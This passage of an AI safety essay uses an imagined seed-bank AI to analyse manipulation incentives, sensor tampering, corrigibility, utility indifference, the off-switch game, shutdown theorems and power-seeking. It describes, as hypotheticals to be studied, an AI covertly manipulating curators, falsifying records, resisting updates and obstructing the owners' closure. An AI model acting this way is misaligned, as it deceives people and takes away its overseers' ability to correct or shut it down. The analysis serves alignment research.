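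This is consistent with the "if and only if" in the criterion, which concerns whether an incentive is possible. If the chain exists, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, though the numbers at a particular seed bank may not. Without the chain, no set of numbers could produce an incentive.

A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An incentive looks the same whether acting on it would save the collection once in a million years or every winter. The formal work therefore supports steps 1 to 3 of the argument and makes them precise, but whether the AI has much to gain from influencing insiders has to be calculated separately.

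### Cutting the losses tenfold

The 1% yearly chance of loss from insiders is the number of entries times the faults per entry times the share of faults left unrepaired. The AI could reduce it to 0.1% by cutting any one of these to a tenth. Break-ins would still add 0.02%, so meeting the owners' limit of 0.1% for the whole bank takes slightly more than a tenfold cut.

Suppose the AI has the alarm described earlier, which flags 95% of faulty entries and 2% of sound ones. The next two numbers are also invented. An honest warning gets an insider to correct a dangerous fault 90% of the time. A message the AI has tuned by trial and error, without regard for truth, succeeds 97% of the time. Recording people without follow-up changes the number of faults by up to 10% in either direction, the range used earlier for the effect of monitoring on conduct.

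| What the AI does | Dangerous faults left per year | Yearly chance of loss, break-ins included | Effect on insiders in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves insiders alone | 1 | 1.02% | None |
| Records entries without follow-up | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.92% to 1.12% | 1,000 entries recorded |
| Gives honest warnings to flagged insiders | 0.145 | 0.165% | About 21 warnings, 20 of them unnecessary |
| Sends flagged insiders the most effective message | 0.0785 | 0.0985% | About 21 messages, 20 of them to people who had done nothing wrong |
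| Turns flagged insiders away | 0.05 | 0.07% | About 21 visits lost, 20 of them harmless |
| Turns everyone away | 0 | 0.02% | 1,000 visits lost |

For honest warnings, the 0.145 consists of 0.05 from faults that the alarm misses and 0.095 from faults that the insider fails to correct after a warning. The last row is realistic only for a short time, since the chillers need technicians.

Judged only by its effect on the seeds, turning everyone away is the best option and giving honest warnings is the fourth best. The owners would care a great deal about the right-hand column, but the AI's target includes nothing from it.

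Monitoring does little to protect a place unless the AI can act on what it learns. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define an *observation incentive* on the same basis. An agent has one if learning a variable before it decides would raise the best expected utility it can achieve. In their example, a system uses a step counter to recommend how many calories someone should eat. An estimate of walking distance based only on the step count would add nothing, because the system already has the count.

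An AI that can only run chillers and already knows how warm the store is may have no use for a curator's name. If the AI can also decide whom to warn or turn away, the name becomes useful, as do the curator's record of mistakes and perhaps how tired the curator looks. Each new power over insiders therefore gives the AI another reason to watch them. The desire for information can also be harmful in itself. The paper on reward tampering mentions an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences, even though its objective gives it no reason to change them.

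### Why the AI might choose persuasion

Turning flagged insiders away leaves a smaller chance of loss than sending them messages, but it is also more conspicuous, which gives the AI a reason to use persuasion instead. A curator who can't get in will complain, and the owners may switch the AI off while they look into it. If the AI persuades the curator to give up a withdrawal, every badge still works, the log lists a thousand authorized entries, and the curator appears to have changed plans voluntarily.

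The risk of a shutdown can outweigh the advantage of refusing entry. Turning flagged insiders away results in 0.000285 fewer expected losses a year than the most effective messages. Dangerous faults occur about once a year, and nothing would repair them with the AI off, so each day without it adds about 1/365, or 0.0027, expected losses. Messages would protect the seeds better if refusing entry had more than about a 10% chance of causing a one-day shutdown in a given year.

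This assumes that the messages cause no trouble. A curator who discovered that the AI had been exaggerating might complain more loudly than one who had found a door locked. The AI therefore has reason to persuade people without their noticing, which is a disturbing result for an AI that has no preference about people at all. Omohundro similarly predicts, on a page of the website Self-Aware Systems, that the chess robot will have no qualms about manipulating others.

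### Honest instruction and manipulation

Honest instruction gives people true and relevant information and leaves them to act on it. Manipulation uses whatever will get people to do what is wanted, even if it is false or gives them no good reason to act. A true statement can also be manipulative if, for example, the AI tells a curator every risk of withdrawing a packet but omits that a duplicate is stored elsewhere.

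At the seed bank, honest warnings leave a 0.165% chance of loss, above the owners' limit of 0.1%, while manipulative messages reduce it to 0.0985%, just below the limit. Owners who insist on this limit and check only whether the AI has met it would unknowingly reward the manipulation. They could avoid this by accepting a higher limit or improving the repairs. The example assumes that honest warnings are 90% effective and manipulative messages are 97% effective. If honest warnings worked equally well, the AI would gain nothing by manipulating people.

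The instrumental control incentive doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of message, since both work through the curator's behavior. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the utility function doesn't make such a distinction either. A recommender's user is in the mood for comedy or drama with equal probability, and will watch anything that suits the mood or is addictive. The recommender knows the mood and scores 1 whenever the user watches. It can get a perfect score either by offering what the user wants or by always offering something addictive, so the score doesn't favor the helpful policy.

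Ward and colleagues propose a test of what an agent is trying to achieve. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. They tried this on GPT-4, a language model they had told to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple, it approved but kept hinting at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. By this definition, GPT-4 intended to get the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

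The researchers had given GPT-4 that goal, so the exchange doesn't show that a model will start steering people without being asked. But nobody told GPT-4 how to pursue the goal, and it used an ordinary conversation about breakfast to do so.

The owners of the seed bank could run a similar test. Suppose the AI keeps telling a curator that a packet of barley is the last of its kind. The owners could make the withdrawal impossible by some other means and see whether the reminders stop. If they do, the reminders were meant to prevent the withdrawal. This wouldn't prove manipulation, because an honest warning would also stop once the packet couldn't be withdrawn. The owners would still have to check whether the reminders were true and whether they left out anything the curator needed to know.

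### The guarded diamond

So far the AI's score has depended on whether the seeds are really alive. In practice, owners have to judge by what they can see, which gives the AI another reason to influence insiders. The best-known example comes from the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, posed in 2021. The problem is how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows when people can't check.

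An AI operates a vault that contains a diamond, and its owners judge its work by watching a camera. The AI can earn their approval by keeping the diamond safe. It can also earn it by letting a thief take the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners see the same image in both cases, so they reward both equally. The chain to the AI's utility is now

protector's action → camera image → owners' belief → utility

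and the diamond itself need not be part of it.

Everitt and colleagues analyze the same problem in a small grid world, where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it appears to have brought to a goal area. The agent sees four squares at a time. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a particular square, as if taping a picture to the camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

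Omohundro had noticed a simpler version of this. A chess robot that maximizes the count of games won in its register can raise the count without playing. He recommends writing the utility function in terms of what people want to happen in the world instead. The diamond example shows why this sensible advice is hard to follow. If the owners train the AI with their own verdicts, a perfect picture of the diamond gets the same verdict as a safe diamond.

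The seed bank's AI could achieve its tenfold improvement by falsifying the temperature records to conceal nine out of ten losses. The yearly chance that the owners learn of a loss would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%, but the seeds would die as often as before.

Different insiders would then pose a threat. A curator who sows a few seeds from each box to see whether they sprout does almost no damage to the collection. An AI scored on living seeds would consider the test harmless and perhaps useful. But the test could expose a loss, so an AI scored on the owners' beliefs would consider that curator the most dangerous person in the building. It might argue that testing wastes rare seeds, or find reasons to postpone the test.

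Everitt and colleagues identify one partial restraint, which is that an agent loses useful information when it falsifies observations that both it and the people judging it rely on. If the AI and the owners read the same thermometer, false readings make it harder for the AI to run the chillers. The restraint disappears if the AI has its own accurate thermometer and can still tamper with the owners' thermometer.

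## Maintainers and the incentive to resist modification

If a curator leaves the door open, the AI can reverse the resulting change in the store. But a technician's update changes the AI itself, which may then have a different target or none. Flint's robot had the same weakness, since it could cope with a moved vase but not with changes to its own parts.

The weakness is also useful because the seed bank's owners can correct a badly chosen target with a short update. *The ground of optimization* points out that redirecting a tree, by contrast, would require someone to edit the genes in all its cells at once. But running a spare chiller would not undo a bad update.

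The robustness of the region is therefore separate from the robustness of its protector. For example, a simple thermostat can keep a store cold when people open the door, even though anyone can turn its dial.

In the discussion that followed Flint's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that as AI systems become more general, they also become robust to more disturbances, possibly including people's attempts to turn them off. This leads an AI to resist modification only if changes to the AI itself are among the disturbances it withstands. Testing the seed bank's AI against open doors and burnt-out compressors doesn't make it resist a technician who tries to modify it.

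An AI protecting stored seeds could come to resist shutdown by accident. If the owners add a standby computer that takes over whenever the main one goes silent, the AI will keep running after a technician switches off the main computer, because the standby responds to a rightful shutdown the same way it responds to a blown fuse. The AI could also resist through planning. If it chooses actions by their effect on the seeds, it can work out that nobody will repair faults while it is off, and treat the technician's visit as another hazard.

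Such an AI would accept some updates. With one dangerous fault a year, an hour without the AI adds 1/8,760, or about 0.00011, to the expected losses. An update that raised the repair rate from 99% to 99.5% would save 0.005 losses a year, about 44 times as much, so the AI should welcome it. The same AI would have reason to obstruct an update that made it release seeds more readily. Welcoming helpful updates is therefore not enough for *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction, modification and shutdown by the people entitled to order them, even when doing so doesn't serve the AI's present target.

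### Closing the bank

The owners of the seed bank may one day decide to close it and give the seeds away. Let the chance of this be 2% a year, another invented number. If the AI's target is "seeds in the vault", it counts the closure as a loss like any other:

Closure: 0.02 a year

Insider faults: 0.01 a year

Break-ins: 0.0002 a year

By this count, the owners' freedom to close their own bank is twice as great a hazard as all curators' and technicians' mistakes, and 100 times as great as burglary. It makes up about two thirds of the total hazard of 0.0302. Better repairs can't reduce it, because closure empties the vault and leaves nothing to repair. To bring the total within the limit of 0.1%, the AI would have to cut the chance of closure by more than 95%, which it could do only by influencing or obstructing the owners.

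The AI could keep the seeds in the vault without locking anyone out. It could put the most encouraging figures at the top of the annual report, or find that the boxes need another inspection before they can travel. The owners probably chose "seeds in the vault" as the target because it is easy to check, not because they meant to run a vault forever. Even if the AI understood this, it would behave the same way, because its score depends on the target they set rather than the one they meant.

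### Corrigibility and utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an incentive to resist modification as the default for almost any agent that maximizes a score. Such an agent judges a proposed new goal by its present one, so it has a reason to prevent the change even if it knows its programmers intended the new goal all along. A corrigible AI would tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably help, without deceiving or manipulating the people making them. It would tend to repair a broken shutdown switch, or at least report it, and any new system it built would be correctable too.

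Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of penalizing the AI for deception or for blocking the switch, because the AI would still gain from influencing its programmers and would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

They then try to solve a small part of the problem, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. It has a normal score, U_N, that applies if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown score, U_S, that rewards stopping if somebody does. Suppose the seed bank's AI expects a normal score of 0.99. If stopping is worth 0.5, the AI gains by keeping technicians away from the button. If stopping is worth 1.5, the AI gains by getting them to press the button, and might warm the store on purpose to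 alarm them.

*Utility indifference* sets the two sides equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, motivates the idea with a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI has an obvious reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it is indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the AI receives U_S + f if someone presses the button, where

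f = E[ U_N | not pressed ] − E[ U_S | pressed ]

The AI recalculates f for each action it considers. If it expects 0.99 from normal operation and 0.9 from a clean shutdown, then f adds 0.09 to the shutdown value, and the AI expects 0.99 either way. It won't give up any expected value to prevent or cause a button press, so it no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the technician's decision.

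But the AI also won't give up any expected score to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the seed bank's AI does the same for its repair machines, and that including a stop command would slow the machines slightly and lower the AI's normal score from 0.99 to 0.9899. Without the command, the machines would keep running after a shutdown and U_S would fall to 0, but f would rise to 0.99 to compensate. The AI expects 0.99 without the command and 0.9899 with it, so it leaves the command out.

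The second failure, which Soares and colleagues call "managing the news", is that an AI can raise its expected score by arranging to be shut down when an outcome is bad. For example, an AI might score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the score is 10. Since f matches the shutdown score to the score in the unpressed case, the AI now expects 10 either way. An AI at the seed bank could do the same by arranging for a technician to switch it off whenever a batch of seeds failed to sprout.

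An AI that is indifferent to being shut down acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. It would therefore have no reason to leave instructions for the staff on running the chillers by hand, no matter how likely a shutdown was.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a solution, across a class of problems in which the agent can switch itself off or rewrite its own rewards. The result covers the class as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a corrigible AI for one seed bank with few powers. But it suggests that the owners would be unwise to rely on finding a cleverer formula for the score.

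### The off-switch game

In the button problem, the AI learns nothing from being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from an AI that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that is worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

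Δ = E[ π(U) × U ] − max{ E[U], 0 }

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The researchers prove that if the person always permits good actions and always stops bad ones, then Δ ≥ 0. If the AI also thinks that U could be either positive or negative, Δ is greater than 0. The off switch is useful to the AI because the person's choice reveals whether the action was a good idea.

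Suppose the seed bank's AI is considering sealing the vault for a week during a heat wave. Sealing it is worth 10 to the owners if nobody urgently needs seeds and −10 if breeders are waiting for them. The table shows how the AI's incentive to ask the owners depends on its confidence that sealing is right and on how often they choose wrongly.

| AI's confidence | Owners' error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Δ |
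|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 70% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.8 | 7.9 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 8 | −2 |

With these payoffs, an AI that thinks sealing is more likely right than wrong gains from asking only if the owners are less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it is 100% confident, asking can never help, and any chance of human error makes asking harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that is certain of U does best by deferring only if the person is perfectly rational.

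A local protector has that certainty about its target by definition. It isn't trying to find out what the owners want, so their decision to close the bank gives it no information about its score. For the AI, the decision is equivalent to a random event that sometimes disables it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider the case where people press the switch at random. Waiting then gives an average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

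The protector may still be uncertain about facts. If a technician stops it from starting a compressor, the most likely explanation is that the compressor is cracked, which is useful information for an AI whose goal is to keep the seeds cold. The argument for deferring therefore still applies to decisions about how to protect the seeds, on which technicians often know more than the AI, but not to decisions about whether to keep protecting them.

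Uncertainty about the target would help only with questions that the owners had left open. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI designed to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off. Likewise, an AI that is unsure whether the owners prefer −18°C or −20°C will ask about the temperature, but if it is sure that the seeds belong in the vault, it won't ask whether the vault should close.

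An AI shouldn't defer to everyone, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. The same applies to an AI protecting a seed bank when schoolchildren visit. But if the AI estimates people's error rates for itself, it can conclude that a technician who wants to switch it off is no better a judge than the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff for designers. An AI that is very sure of what people want, and knows them to be irrational, has less reason to allow a shutdown, while one that is very unsure is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's reply as a message and shows that the human has no incentive to lie in it. This removes one possible difficulty, but doesn't help when the message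 is of no use to the AI.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how general this problem is in *The shutdown problem* (2024), which proves three theorems about agents that need not maximize a single score. One theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what would happen then. The proof has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and cares about tampering with the button only for its results.

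An agent with no preference about the button would be safe, but another theorem shows that such neutrality is rare. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and may have a short or a long working life, with 0 to 5 discoveries in each, which makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more discoveries to fewer in lives of the same length. It can then lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs, so in the other 30 or more it has a reason to hasten or delay its shutdown. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal, and a small improvement to either option breaks an exact tie.

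According to the remaining theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. For example, a fairly patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If an extra day with no discoveries is worth nothing to it, it will also give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. This is awkward for the seed bank, which needs an unusually patient AI to look after seeds that might go unplanted for decades.

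Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, because there are so many ways to tamper. An AI that has learned not to block the button could still build a decoy, offer misleading arguments against pressing the real button, or hide the conduct that would make people want to press it. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the AI from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

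*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, cites a proposal that deals with the second worry. In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon suggested making the penalty for evading shutdown infinitely larger than the value of any task. No opportunity could then outweigh the penalty, but the designers would still have to define evasion. Soares and colleagues had also noted in 2015 that an AI that must preserve its shutdown behavior at all costs might use its resources to check repeatedly that it can still be switched off, instead of keeping the seeds frozen.

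*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the opposite remedy of giving an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI with access to its own off switch would press it, so a dangerous AI would stop itself instead of escaping. The paper acknowledges the objection that an AI without such access might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that the problem is not so serious. At the seed bank, the AI's simplest way to get switched off would be to let a few boxes spoil.

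### Incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they shut down at the same time. Such an agent chooses at random between shutting down earlier and shutting down later, however much better one of those options becomes.

In the real world, an agent rarely chooses its lifespan outright, because its actions only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley argues that an agent with these preferences won't give up anything to change that likelihood. In the following example, a misaligned agent values only paperclips and must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown.

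| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that picks the option with the best average outcome resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options row by row and ignores the probabilities. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each row, so it doesn't resist. The main attraction of the idea is that it works even if the designers don't give the agent good values.

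The argument holds only if the agent must give something up to resist, and Thornley admits that occasionally it won't have to. For example, the agent might build its factory on top of the off switch just because that was the most convenient site. Putting several switches in different places would make this unlikely. The agent can also "manage the news", as an indifferent agent can, but only if it can commit itself in advance.

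Recklessness is a more serious drawback for the seed bank. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2. Theft would almost certainly get it shut down before it could earn a further $100, but the agent steals anyway, because stealing yields more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

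At the seed bank, the risk of being switched off made manipulative messages more attractive to the AI than turning flagged insiders away. An AI with incomplete preferences would ignore that risk and lock people out openly. This is better for the owners, who can see a locked door and switch the AI off, but flagged curators would still be locked out until then.

Thornley's proposal covers shutdown, but Thornley notes that corrigibility also requires an agent to accept modification. The owners could try to close this gap by making a shutdown part of every update, but this may not work if the AI's target includes the condition of the seeds after it stops. The AI may then have no preference about when the technicians switch it off and still try to influence what they install.

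There is some evidence that developers can train such preferences. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), working with Thornley, put agents in small grids where they collected coins and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The researchers ran each agent through the same situation repeatedly and reduced its reward when it kept choosing the same lifespan. The agent couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose at random. On 200 test grids the agents hadn't seen, those trained with two different methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two lifespans. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, the share of available coins they collected in the chosen lifespan. A language model that answered multiple-choice versions of the problem scored 0.96 and 1.0.

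These agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the available coins than agents with ordinary training, which suggests that neutrality needn't make an agent worse at its task. However, the tested agents are very different from a protector that can talk to its technicians, and the usefulness score doesn't count anything an agent loses by not extending its life.

### Thorstad's reply

That omission is one of Thorstad's complaints in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). If pressing the delay button gives access to a large pile of coins, an ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral one picks at random, however large the pile. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. Thorstad calls the difference a "safety tax" and doubts that the added safety justifies it. The random choice should matter less outside the tests, where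 nearly every action leaves some chance of each lifespan and Thornley's agent needn't pick at random. The agent can also invest for the long term, but it still won't give anything up to stay in service, even when its owners would want it to.

Thorstad mainly argues that the theorems leave out how a request to stop can affect what an AI prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, and an AI that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it. Either of these considerations can undo the conclusion that the AI will resist.

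Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In a new situation, goals that favor doing something else then easily outnumber goals that favor shutdown. Thorstad objects that training carries over to new cases, so an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. If that is right, practice shutdowns at the seed bank should make the AI more likely to accept a real one. Language models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, but Thorstad argues that clearer instructions removed much of the effect.

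Thorstad argues persuasively that the theorems alone don't show that AI systems would resist shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe for humanity. This is less reassuring about an AI that protects a single place. A request to close a seed bank involves no warning of catastrophe, and an AI whose only target is the condition of its region has no separate respect for the person asking. The respect Thorstad identifies would make an AI give up the seeds when told to, but the owners would have to build it in.

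### A protector that wears out

The seed bank's AI would be worse off if it drove its technicians away, because its spare chillers depend on them. Suppose that a year without servicing would reduce the AI's repair rate from 99% to 90%. Expected losses from insider faults would then rise by 0.09, from 0.01 to 0.1. Even if barring every technician made closure impossible, it would remove a hazard of only 0.02. Barring them would increase the total hazard once the repair rate fell below 97%.

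None of Thornley's conditions prevents an AI from seeking maintenance. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a breakdown doesn't count as shutdown. In Thornley's example, a neutral trash-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic because being hit by a car would leave it useless until its shutdown time. The seed bank's AI could likewise call a technician to check a rattling compressor while remaining neutral about when the technicians switch it off.

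This dependence gives the AI a reason to keep technicians coming, but that is not a reason to obey them. Instead of barring everyone, the AI would do better to admit the people who service the chillers and obstruct those who come to change its software or pack up the boxes. This would keep its 99% repair rate and reduce the chance of closure. The AI might book services for days when a compliant technician is on duty, rate that technician highly in its reports, or ask for a rule that nobody may touch the computer during a chiller repair. Companies that must be audited have a similar interest in who audits them. If the owners cut the maintenance budget, the AI would have a new reason to influence them.

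An AI's dependence on technicians brings it closer to deferring to them if they act together. Thornley suggests that people could pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents they notice resisting shutdown. If the seed bank's technicians would refuse to service the chillers for a year after catching the AI obstructing a closure, the AI would risk 0.09 to save at most 0.02. The threat would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 22%.

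That calculation applies while closure is only a 2% possibility. Once the owners have decided to close the bank, an AI with the target "seeds in the vault" will certainly fail if it complies. If it can resist successfully, losing its technicians for a year leaves it with roughly a 10% chance of failure, so the threat of losing them no longer deters it. That threat also weakens as the AI's repair machines become able to service the chillers without them.

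The owners could make it harder for the AI to accept some maintenance and refuse the rest by starting every service with a full shutdown. It then couldn't get its compressors repaired without letting someone switch it off. This would give it a reason to accept a shutdown when it expects to be restarted with the same target, but not to accept the one that closes the bank.

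## The view that a protector can repair damage and leave people alone

Losses at the seed bank depend on how many faults people cause and how many of those the AI fails to repair. The case for control rests mainly on the number of faults. But if the AI repaired nearly all of them, it would gain little from influencing curators, even if they made as many mistakes as they do now.

Flint's program for computing the square root of two protects its answer purely by repair. In the code printed in *The ground of optimization*, each pass checks how far the square of the current guess is from 2 and moves the guess a little closer to the answer. If someone overwrites the guess, the next pass does the same with the new value. The program does not detect the change, identify who made it or prevent another.

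The printed code recovers only from positive guesses up to about 15.8, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program settles on −1.414, whose square is also 2. With 0, it stops at once and reports 0. With 100, the guesses swing more and more widely until the program crashes. Flint does say that every basin of attraction has an outer rim beyond which the system no longer returns to its target.

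### Feedback and feedforward

The square-root program relies on *feedback*. Like a thermostat, it measures a deviation and corrects it, whatever the cause. *Feedforward* uses information about a cause before the deviation appears. If a curator has booked a delivery of fifty warm boxes for ten o'clock, the AI can cool the store a little more at nine. It can also change the cause, by asking the curator to bring the boxes in small batches or by refusing the delivery.

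Feedback requires no information about people, but it can't keep the temperature constant, because a thermostat responds to an open door only once the air has begun to warm. It therefore protects a place only if small deviations are harmless. Seeds in cold storage meet this condition, since a few hours at −15°C won't kill them.

Chilling the store in advance involves some monitoring, but the AI needs only a calendar entry, and the curator's plans stay the same. Feedforward becomes control of the curator only if the AI takes away their options instead of preparing for what they will do.

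### Ashby's law

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. His *law of requisite variety* applies when any one response, used against different disturbances, leads to different outcomes. In that case

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose nine kinds of fault would warm the seed store by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9°C, and the AI can respond by removing 0, 3 or 6°C. It removes nothing after the three mildest faults, 3°C after the next three and 6°C after the three worst. The store always ends up 1, 2 or 3°C too warm. No other use of these responses could produce fewer than three outcomes, because nine faults divided by three responses is three. The AI would need nine responses to bring the store to the same temperature after every fault.

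Repair and control can both satisfy the inequality, and the law doesn't determine how to close the gap. The owners could give the chillers more settings or accept a wider range of temperatures. The AI could also reduce the number of disturbances by restricting the curators. If they could cause only the three mildest faults, the store would stay within 3°C of its target without any response.

### Better repair instead of fewer faults

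The same substitution works for the losses that insiders cause. Raising the repair rate from 99% to 99.9% reduces them from 0.01 to 0.001 a year, as a tenfold cut in faults would. To meet the owners' limit for the whole bank, including break-ins, the AI must either raise the repair rate to 99.92% or cut faults by 92%.

The AI could reach a repair rate of 99.92% without a very reliable backup. Its present repairs fail once in 100 faults. If a second repair system steps in whenever the first fails, and itself fails 8% of the time, the share of faults left unrepaired is 0.01 × 0.08, or 0.0008. This calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If one in ten of the first system's failures also disables the second, as a power cut might, the share rises to 0.00172, which exceeds the bank's limit.

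Slowing the damage gives the AI more time to repair it. Suppose the store takes 24 hours to reach a dangerous temperature, and an unfinished repair has the same chance of being finished in each hour. If 99% of repairs are finished in time, the average repair takes about 5.2 hours. With enough insulation to keep the seeds safe for 37 hours, 99.92% would be finished in time. Insulation adds this time without delaying anyone, whereas guards at a nuclear site gain time by delaying an intruder.

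The owners could also keep a duplicate collection elsewhere, as depositors at Svalbard do. If each store has a 1.02% yearly chance of loss and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is about 0.01%. Even if every seed in the building died, the AI could repair the damage by restocking from the surviving copy.

### Relative cost and stopping points

Better repair also reduces what the AI can gain by controlling people. The alarm described earlier catches 95% of faulty entries, so turning away everyone it flags prevents 0.95 faults a year. The benefit depends on how many of those faults the AI would have failed to repair.

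| Repair rate | Expected yearly losses if the AI leaves insiders alone | Reduction from turning flagged insiders away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1002 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 0.0102 | 0.0095 |
| 99.92% | 0.001 | 0.00076 |
| 100% | 0.0002 | 0 |

Real repairs are never perfect, so the AI always has some reason to control people. Whether it acts on that reason depends on the drawbacks of control and on whether it ever regards the seeds as safe enough.

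Suppose the second repair system costs $20,000 a year and the AI has to meet the limit as cheaply as possible. If lost visits cost it nothing, it will turn away about 21 people a year instead of buying the system. Repair can replace control, but the AI will choose it only if the owners charge it more than roughly $950 for each lost visit.

The square-root program stops once the slope it measures falls below a hundred-millionth. Other targets have no stopping point. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a person working to make money, whose bank balance has no upper bound. A protector has to keep working because another curator may come in tomorrow, but it can repair faults without trying to lower a risk that is already within the limit. With a repair rate of 99.92%, an AI that aims for 99.9% safety gains nothing by influencing insiders. An AI that maximizes the chance of survival,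 like Mickey's broom, could still raise it by 0.00076.

### Occupants of heated and cooled buildings

Climate control in ordinary buildings involves the same choices. Engineers often treat the people inside as disturbances, since a seated adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat and thirty people warm a meeting room about as much as a 3-kilowatt heater. A thermostat reacts once the room has warmed, but a controller that uses the booking calendar or a carbon dioxide sensor can start cooling sooner. Some building managers go further and put a locked cover over the thermostat so that occupants can't change the setting.

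Many offices compromise by letting occupants change the temperature, then returning the setting to normal after a few hours. This is repair rather than control, because people keep the option and the system undoes the effect later. A seed bank could do the same with its inner door by letting a curator hold it open for ten minutes before it closes.

The comparison favors tolerance more in an office than in a seed bank. An office is meant to be comfortable for the people in it, so someone who turns down the heat gives the controller useful information. A curator who warms the seed store because the cold is unpleasant to work in provides no evidence about what the seeds need.

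### Turner's theorems on power

Good repairs would be less reassuring if capable AI systems sought power whatever their targets. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known theorems on this question. Their model has a finite number of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

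POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent can expect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values future rewards compared with present ones. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, so power means the ability to achieve many different goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state in which it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

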